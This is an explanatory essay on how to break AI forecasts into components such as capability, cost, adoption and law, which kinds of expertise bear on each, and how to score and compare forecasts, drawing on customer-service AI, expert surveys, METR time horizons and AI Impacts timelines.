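# Which kinds of expertise bear on which AI forecasting questions

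## The parts of an AI forecast and the kinds of knowledge they call on

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect work, markets, security and law. Governments want these estimates to plan regulation or electricity supply, companies to decide what to build and whom to hire, and researchers to judge which dangers are close. Forecasters include people who train AI models, people who study economic growth, chip factories or legislatures, and generalists with a good record of predicting all sorts of events. They often disagree, and one common reason is that a single sentence about the future of AI can contain several predictions, each requiring different knowledge.

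Take an ordinary claim: by the end of 2029, AI will handle a large share of customer-support calls. Real versions of it circulate widely. In March 2025 the consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only producing text, would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention by 2029 and so cut operating costs by 30%. For the plainer claim about calls to come true, four things have to hold:

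1. The systems can do the work, so that a caller with a billing dispute ends up with the right correction on the account.
2. Running them is cheap enough, compared with paying people to answer the phone.
3. Firms adopt them, which means buying them, connecting them to company records and trusting them with customers.
4. The law allows it.

Each of these is a component of the forecast, a part that someone can judge separately from the rest.

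There is decent evidence on how well AI does the work itself. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies. They checked whether each call left the company database in the correct state and whether the agent had told the caller what it needed to. The models completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and callers who talked over the agent. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. The voice figures were soon out of date. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a web page from the company whose staff led the work and which sells customer-service AI, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Whether a machine can settle a billing dispute by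 phone at all is a feasibility judgment, and it is a good deal easier to make than the timing judgment of whether a machine will do so as reliably as a person by 2029.

Gartner's 30% saving seems to conflict with another estimate of its own. TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers* attributes to Gartner the estimate that by 2030 each problem generative AI resolves will cost more than $3, possibly more than some outsourced human agents. Both could be right, because a company might save money against its own salaried staff and still pay more than a cheap call centre abroad would charge. Judging the cost component requires knowing wages, vendors' pricing and the running cost of the models, and a researcher who trains speech models may know only the last of these.

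Adoption is less clear-cut, because a firm can use AI without letting it complete any task. Knight (2026), in *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration*, describes a market where use is widespread but few firms have connected their systems, data and workflows well enough to resolve a customer's problem from start to finish. Her article came from an industry summit and seems to rely on a vendor's view, so it is a poor basis for a percentage, but the distinction between using AI and resolving problems with it is sound. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) also predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is consistent with the 80% prediction, because a company can automate most of its calls and still employ people for the rest.

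The legal component is less of a yes-or-no question than it sounds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* explains that chatbots may still answer first, but they cannot pretend to be people or be the only option. National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* adds that the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the telephone as well as online, and requires them to offer a simple way out of the automated system during business hours. New York City proposed a similar rule in October 2026 (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*), and Spain's customer service law, which also bears on access to a human agent, takes full effect on 28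 December 2026 (Solis, 2026, *Spain's Ley SAC (Ley 10/2025)*). All of these rules still allow AI to answer the phone, so the share of calls it handles in those places will depend partly on how many callers choose to speak to a person, and lawyers have no special insight into that.

The components also affect one another. Firms adopted chatbots, the chatbots annoyed people, and a legislator responded with the California bill, presented in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) as relief from "frustrating AI chatbot loops".

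### Four things people mean by expertise

"Expertise" can mean at least four different things, and a person can easily have one of them and lack the other three. Advice to "ask an expert" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of expertise is needed.

One kind of knowledge is knowledge of how something works. An engineer who designs speech models can explain why an agent that mishears a spelled-out surname will fail to verify the caller, but that knowledge doesn't help her estimate how long a bank takes to replace its phone system. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Their example is the financial analyst who judges well whether a firm will succeed commercially but has no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

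Private information, meaning unpublished facts known inside an organisation, can help a forecaster who has no technical knowledge. Suppose a clerk in an airline's accounts office has seen a signed contract that moves half the airline's calls to an AI vendor next spring. Even if he doesn't know what a language model is, he can predict what the airline will do better than a computer science professor who hasn't seen the contract.

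Forecasters can also draw on knowledge of how similar cases went. A statistician with a file of ten thousand past loans can estimate what share of the next batch will default without having met a borrower or worked in a bank. She is using a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Base rates are easy to underrate because using them takes so little understanding. Kahneman and Klein recount that in 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought one cause was that clinicians tended to ignore base rates when they considered an individual patient. For AI, it is difficult to find comparable past cases. Automated phone menus are one candidate for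 the support-call claim, but they were never used to settle disputes.

The last kind of expertise is measured skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions, have been checked by others and found very accurate. One might be a retired pharmacist who has never written a line of code. Subject experts, in turn, commonly lack forecasting skill. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. It is reasonable to doubt that skill at forecasting elections and ceasefires carries over to a question about AI in 2029, and whether it does can't be determined from the record alone.

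Kahneman and Klein agree that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of a valid judgment, and that people who know a subject well are prone to overconfidence just outside the tasks they have practised.

### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

Forecasting skill is measurable only if the forecasts are specific enough to turn out wrong. Gartner's headline prediction contains no probability. If AI resolves 65% of common issues in 2029, one reader will call that a near miss and another a failure. A probability forecast avoids this dispute by giving the probability of a clearly defined event, such as a 70% chance that AI handles at least half of customer-support calls to large American companies in the last three months of 2029.

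Even that forecast needs a resolution, meaning a date and a rule for judging it right or wrong. The rule has to define which companies count as large, who does the counting, and what "handle" means. In California after January 2027, an AI could answer every call a company receives but finish far fewer. PYMNTS reports that since May 2026 the software company Zendesk has separately counted conversations that an AI started and a human finished, and billed for them differently. A forecaster could reasonably use the same distinction.

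The feasibility component needs the same care. The *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, lists a task success rate of 85.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads with 52% Real‑World Success*, a secondhand account of results from the same firm, reports 38.8% for that model on τ-Voice. It also reports 52.1% for the xAI model that Sierra puts at 67%. A question such as "will voice agents succeed at 80% of tasks by 2027?" can't be answered unless it specifies the test, and preferably also who runs it.

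Once an event has resolved, the usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. For a forecast of 80%:

Event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
Event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all her questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers, so it is worth checking which version a table uses before comparing scores.)

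Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about eight in ten of the events she gave an 80% chance took place. A single forecast cannot show whether she is well calibrated. If she gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, she may have been badly wrong, or it may have been one of the two in ten that she should expect not to happen.

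The Brier score penalizes overconfidence. If a set of events happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% for each will average 0.16. One who says 99% will do slightly better on most of them but average about 0.196, a worse score, because the misses add so much. But good calibration alone is not very useful. A person who knows that one bill in twenty becomes law and says 5% for every bill will be well calibrated but no help in predicting which bill will pass. A forecaster who is well calibrated and can also tell the cases apart will get a better Brier score.

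### Conditional forecasts, and targets that look like forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability or estimate that assumes something else has happened. An unconditional forecast accounts for all the ways things may go. Specialists switch between the two without noticing because they tend to assume that everything outside their specialty stays the same.

Suppose a banking analyst puts a 60% chance on a certain bank moving half its calls to AI by the end of 2029. Ask her about Washington and it emerges that she had assumed no new federal law. There is a candidate for one: the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill which, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is meant to ensure that callers can speak to a human located in the United States. Say a political analyst gives a law of that kind a 25% chance, and the banking analyst thinks that under it the bank's chance of moving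 half its calls would fall to 20%. The figures are invented, but the method is general:

(0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 50%

The unconditional forecast is 50%. The 60% was a sound answer to a different question, and reporting it as the bank's chance of switching would leave out the political risk.

People make the opposite mistake when they combine components. Combining the four support-call claims requires the probability of adoption given that the systems work and are affordable. If whoever supplied that probability has already lowered it because the systems might not work, multiplying it by the probability that they work counts the same risk twice.

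Targets can also be mistaken for forecasts. A target is a date or level that an organisation is trying to reach, and it may differ from the organisation's best guess about what will happen. For example, AB 1609 sets a standard of 15 minutes for connecting a customer to a person, or else a callback appointment within one business day, but according to PYMNTS, a company that makes a reasonable effort complies even when it misses the standard. The legislature wants companies to aim for 15 minutes, while a forecast of how long a caller in Fresno will actually wait in 2027 could be 5 minutes or 40.

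Corporate announcements are similar. If a bank announces that AI will take 60% of its calls by 2028, its managers may have picked the number to push their staff or to please investors. The announcement is still evidence, since a company that sets such a goal usually spends money on it. But before treating the 60% as a forecast, one would want to know how likely the managers think they are to reach it and how often the bank has met similar goals.

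### Why feedback matters, and where it comes quickly

Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to learn and long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also call for immediate and accurate feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

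Of the four support-call claims, the one about whether the systems can do the work gets the quickest feedback. New voice models come out every few months, and anyone with access can soon score them on a test such as τ-Voice. Feedback on costs is almost as quick, since vendors change their prices and firms see their bills. Feedback on adoption is slower. A company may take years to move from a trial to using the systems for most of its calls, and its survey answers in the meantime may not match what happens on its phone lines.

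Forecasts about whether a bill will pass can resolve within months, but one result is limited evidence about the next bill, which will have a different sponsor and different opponents. AB 1609 was introduced in January 2026 and signed in September, about eight months later. The best voice score rose from 30% to 67% in roughly the same time. The law's effect on the share of calls that AI handles in California can't be observed before 2027.

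Sierra acknowledges that the callers in τ-Voice are simulated and speak only English, with synthetic accents. A researcher who follows the leaderboard closely gets quick feedback and can become good at predicting the next score. That practice is useful, but it prepares her much less for predicting how often real customers will get their refunds.

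## Splitting a question and finding where the experts disagree

Two forecasters can give very different probabilities that AI will handle half of customer-support calls by the end of 2029 and still agree about most of what the answer depends on. Whoever commissioned the forecast needs to know where they disagree to decide whom to ask next, and a simple procedure can usually find this out.

The first step is to write the resolution rule, because until both forecasters are answering the same question, they may disagree only about what the words mean. Suppose they agree that a call counts as handled only if no person takes over.

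The next step is to list what must be true for that to happen. The four components of the support-call claim are a good start, but for each one, the forecaster needs to check whether the event could happen without it. "Cheaper than human agents" is unnecessary, because a company that can't hire enough staff might pay extra for AI. "Affordable enough for firms to want it" is necessary. Including unnecessary conditions makes the forecast too low.

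The next step is to put the components in order, so that each forecaster judges each one assuming the earlier ones hold. Here the order could be capability, cost, law and adoption. In an invented example, a speech researcher and a call-centre consultant both put 90% on the cost being acceptable and 90% on the law leaving firms free to choose. The researcher gives a 90% chance that the systems will be good enough and an 80% chance that firms will then hand over half their calls. The consultant gives 80% and 30%. Multiplying each forecaster's four probabilities gives 58% for the researcher and 19% for the consultant.

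Swapping one answer at a time shows which component drives the disagreement. If the consultant accepts the researcher's view of the technology, her forecast rises from 19% to 22%. If she instead accepts his view of how firms behave, it rises to 52%. They disagree mostly about adoption, so consulting a second speech researcher would add very little.

### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

This multiplication works for an event that either happens or doesn't. Economic growth will be some number whatever happens with AI, so a forecaster has to ask how that number changes as AI improves. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used scenarios to do this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The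 survey took eight hours on average.

Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, covering research, software, creative work, customer service and robots. In the slow scenario, a company that adds AI to its customer service team can expect it to resolve most complaints. In the moderate one, the company could probably replace nearly the whole team, and in the rapid one, no human agent does the job better. A capability counts only if AI can perform it about as cheaply and reliably as a professional. The scenarios therefore include cost but not adoption or law, which participants had to consider when they forecast the economy.

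Participants gave a probability for each scenario. They also forecast economic growth twice over, first unconditionally and then on the assumption that each scenario had come true. The medians were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth 2025–29, unconditional | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, unconditional | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
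| AI specialists | 30% | 50% | 15% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 46% | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 30% | 45% | 19% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(Growth is the average yearly change in US GDP over the five years. Median probabilities need not add up to 100%.)

The economists' average probabilities were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. They thought substantial progress more likely than not, yet their unconditional growth forecast was barely above the 2.4% average of 2021–2025. The reason they gave most often was delay, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and limited supplies of energy and chips.

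The economists' conditional and unconditional forecasts are reasonably consistent. For 2025–29, the median economist forecast 2.0% growth under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these forecasts by the average probability of each scenario gives about 2.5%, the same as the unconditional median.

The four groups give similar unconditional growth forecasts for 2025–29. Their forecasts differ more if AI progress is rapid, and by 2045–49 the AI specialists' forecast is almost two points above the economists'.

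### Dividing up the disagreement

Tom Cunningham had looked at the same kind of disagreement in a 2025 post, *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth*. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argues that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work.

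They tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread in a set of forecasts into parts with different causes. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Imagine picking an economist at random, finding out whether rapid progress happens, and then drawing a growth rate from the range that this economist thinks possible in that case. Call the growth rate Y, the economist I, and the answer about rapid progress R. With E for an average, the variance of Y has four parts:

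Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The rows of this table follow the order of the formula, with the economists' results for growth and for the share of adults who have or are seeking work:

| Source of the spread | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
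| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| One economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy, and Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about where the main dispute lies.

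The last row is so small because it equals the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress multiplied by the square of the extra growth that rapid progress brings, and both are small. Half of the economists put the probability between 6.7% and 20%, and the published shares imply only about one percentage point of extra growth for 2025–29. So the row depends on how much people think AI matters as well as on how much they disagree about its progress. The paper's worked example has two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. In this example, disagreement about capability is 11% of the variance and disagreement about the economy is only 3%. Cunningham could well be right about people who expect explosive growth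 from advanced AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

### What the scenarios can hide

The method is also biased towards attributing disagreement to economics. Participants gave a full range of outcomes only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so the calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Two economists could agree about the economic effect of every level of AI, while one is almost sure of slow progress and the other is almost sure of moderate progress. The second would expect higher growth in the merged scenario, and the decomposition would count the gap as a disagreement about economics. This could matter a good deal, since the merged scenario accounts for 10.5 of the 16.1 points in the second row of the table.

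The published quartiles allow a rough check that keeps the three scenarios separate. If the economists' growth forecasts stay at their medians and the probability of slow progress rises from its lower quartile, 16.8%, to its upper quartile, 60%, with moderate and rapid kept in proportion, expected growth for 2025–29 falls from about 2.6% to 2.3%. If the probabilities stay at their averages and all three growth forecasts rise from their lower to their upper quartiles, expected growth rises from about 2.0% to 2.9%. The economic disagreement still has the larger effect, by nearly three to one, or about seven to one after squaring to compare variances. The decomposition gives a ratio of more than fifty to one. Even seven to one probably overstates the economic disagreement, since the check assumes that an economist who is optimistic about one scenario is optimistic about all three.

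The rapid scenario has no upper limit. One participant may imagine AI that just meets the description while another imagines AI far beyond it, and their growth forecasts will differ for that reason.

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, but participants also forecast the economy of 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still disagree widely about AI in the 2040s, and the decomposition has to count that as disagreement about economics. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 11.6% of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Some of the increase may come from differing views of AI after 2030, though economists would presumably disagree more about a distant year anyway.

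Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, that each scenario bundles thinking tasks with physical ones. They believe the effect is limited, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots. That is a fair response to the bundling problem, but it doesn't address the merged scenario or the 2030 cut-off. The results therefore support only a weaker conclusion, that for growth in this decade, these economists disagree more about what AI will do to the economy than about what AI will be able to do.

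### Comparing professions on one panel

The largest regular comparison of computer scientists and economists finds little difference between their answers as groups, which is surprising if economists mostly disagree about economics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Connacher Murphy and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the panel behind this comparison, LEAP, which answers monthly surveys about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. It began in June 2025 and should run for three years. The first three surveys covered 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

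Surveying the same people again shows who changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate real updating from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reported the first round that repeated a question from the panel's opening survey, on AI's effect on society by 2040.

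In those first three surveys, the researchers compared each pair of expert professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used. Individual experts disagreed widely, however. Asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less. An expert's profession was little help in predicting which of these groups they were in.

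There are at least three ways to read this.

One explanation is that the professions draw on the same public evidence. An economist and a computer scientist can both look up the latest benchmark scores, and surveys often supply past data next to the question. Karger and colleagues displayed historical growth prominently and suspect that this may have pulled participants' forecasts towards it. If so, profession should matter more where one group has private information, such as the results of unreleased models. The panel would have trouble detecting this, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

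Another is selection. An economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month is probably more interested in AI than most economists are, and may have absorbed the views of people who build it. This effect is hard to measure in the panel, but the growth survey gives some idea of its size. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. When Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region to match the invitation list, the median growth forecast for 2045–49 under rapid progress dropped from 4.0% to 3.5%. The reweighting couldn't correct for interest in AI, which nobody recorded.

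The third reading is that professional expertise matters little for these questions, but the panel's February 2026 survey, which repeated part of the growth study, is some evidence against it. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, and the median economist gave it 20%. If rapid progress did happen, though, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% a year in 2025–29, while the economists expected 3.0%. The gap is uncertain, because each group had only about 50 people and half of the computer scientists gave answers between 3.5% and 9.3%. Still, it suggests that comparing whole forecasts can hide a disagreement about one component, in this case an economic one, which is outside the computer scientists' field.

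None of this shows which profession is more accurate. Several of the panel's questions were due to resolve by the end of 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published scores by profession, either overall or for each component. The nearest comparison is from an earlier tournament, in which subject experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to AI results that then occurred and superforecasters gave 9.7%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, a secondary account that needs checking against the original. If correct, these figures would favour subject knowledge on the capability component, but they don't compare computer scientists with economists.

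### A vote share mistaken for a probability

People mistook the panel's most quoted early result for the probability of rapid progress. The institute described the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for the world. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report and announcement presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

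Yarrow Bouchard objected in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give her a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is

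(0.10 × 90%) + (0.90 × 15%) = 22.5%

That is almost exactly the published average, but it comes from someone who thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as the headline implied. Other experts may have misread the question and given their own probability, so no formula can recover what the panel believed.

The institute used the odd wording because "rapid progress" has no official measure, and a future vote gives the question an answer that the organisers can use to score and reward forecasts. By early December 2025, after Bouchard and another forum writer had pressed the point, the institute had corrected the sentence in both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common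 choice. Their percentages are therefore probabilities, though they concern the judgment of experts who could be wrong.

Bouchard also complains that neither survey has an option for less progress than the slow scenario, which already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. This may lead people to think of large advances as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If panelists disagreed that much about what AI could do in 2025, that explains some of their disagreement about 2030.

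## Asking AI researchers whether a thing can be done, and when

When two forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, a natural next step is to ask an AI researcher when it will happen. To answer, the researcher has to judge both whether it can be done and how long it will take, and researchers agree far more about feasibility than about timing.

In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, only 3.9% said that nobody can build it, while 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Just over half thought it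 would take a fundamental breakthrough. With 103 people the percentages are rough, and some of the disagreement must come from the definition, since researchers looking at the same products disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

Interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar results (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, with each system helping to build a better one, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Company staff see unpublished results, which may explain some of this difference.

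### Why "it can be done" is usually the safer claim

A demonstration is the best evidence that something can be done. If a voice model has corrected a billing error on a test account, another researcher can rerun the test to check the result. An existence proof is weaker because it shows that something is possible without showing how. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight centuries before anyone had an engine light enough for an aircraft, and people often cite the human brain in the same way when they argue about general intelligence.

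Known limits can show that a thing can't be done. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a researcher can rule out a perfect checker of that kind without trying to build one.

One success shows that a thing can be done, but showing that it can't be done requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. That takes a proof like Turing's on the halting problem, and such proofs usually cover less than people would like. Turing's does not rule out an AI that finds the faults in nearly all the software people actually write. Without a proof, "it can't be done" tends to mean that the speaker knows of no method that works. That is useful for forecasting the next year or two, but it is weak evidence about the next twenty. Even great scientists have relied on it too heavily, as the physicists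 Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi did with nuclear energy in the 1930s.

Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI models whose scores at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step. Anyone who had tested those models only with ordinary prompts and concluded that they couldn't do the sums would have been wrong about what they could already do. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

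A demonstration supports a researcher's claim that "it can be done" only for what was demonstrated. A voice model that completes two-thirds of simulated calls shows that a machine can settle some disputes, but not that it can settle nearly all of them or do so for less than a person costs. Test scores can also mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, reports evidence across widely used benchmarks that test material has leaked into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

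In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told researchers to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This definition lets a researcher judge feasibility from what she knows about methods. But to name the year in which a task will become feasible, she also has to guess how fast money, compute and effort will become available.

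Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if each of five inputs had been halved. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The averages were fairly close together, and so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that some had probably misread the question. Still, the answers give little support to the idea that the pace of AI is mainly a question for people who design algorithms.

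### From 16 hours to a month of work

The arithmetic behind a judgment about timing is easiest to see with the time horizon, a measure published by METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives skilled people and AI systems the same kinds of task and measures each task's length by how long the people take. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

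Suppose a client wants to know when the horizon will reach a month of work, which is about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, and since 2 to the power 3.4 is about 10.4, the horizon has to double 3.4 times:

months needed = log₂(167 ÷ 16) × doubling time in months

The doubling time depends on whose trend one uses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later found about four months, though for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 give about seven months. This table shows how long each trend would take to lift the horizon from 16 hours to a month of work, and also to one year and three years:

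| Doubling time | To one month (167 hours) | To one year (2,000 hours) | To three years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | 60 months |

Within a column, every row has the same starting point, goal and formula, so the difference between 10 months and 24 comes entirely from the choice of trend. Knowing how a language model works doesn't tell a forecaster which trend to choose. A researcher may know something relevant, for instance that the recent speed-up came from a training method that is nearly exhausted, which would be a reason to expect slower doubling. But someone who knows how many chips the laboratories will receive next year may have just as good a reason to favour one trend over another.

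The choice of column is a separate judgment about how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, has lowered the horizon it requires from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by 5, 6 or 11 months, depending on the trend. Reasonable people can disagree about the requirement, partly because a system with a 50% horizon of one month still fails at half of month-long tasks.

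METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. The table's starting point is therefore uncertain, and if the true horizon was 32 hours, every entry falls by one doubling, or three to seven months. More seriously, until METR has enough longer tasks, its measurements can't show whether the trend is continuing, speeding up or flattening out, which is what a forecaster most needs to know to choose a row.

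### Two nearly identical questions, decades apart

Most forecasts by AI researchers are dates given without a formula. The largest collection comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its questions about the distant future come in two versions. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

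Since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The answers ought to be close, but they never have been:

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
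| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 date is 122 years after the first survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and her colleagues. AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates given here for it come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and need checking against the paper. Portfolio says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and the answers were more than 18 months old when published. It also says the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names.

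Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Respondents who had just considered surgeons may well have been thinking about manual work, whereas "tasks" may suggest desk work. Some respondents may also have given the date when employers would actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

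That last misreading is easy to make. According to the RAND review, the full automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording contradicts this. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and people checked it. If the people checking it missed the mistake, a busy researcher could make it while answering the survey.

The gap is also much narrower for the dates by which respondents saw a 10% chance, which in 2023 were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The two groups of respondents therefore differed less about how soon it might happen than about how long it might take, and the distant dates depend heavily on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points and then average everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should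 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so any forecast for them after about 2073 is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

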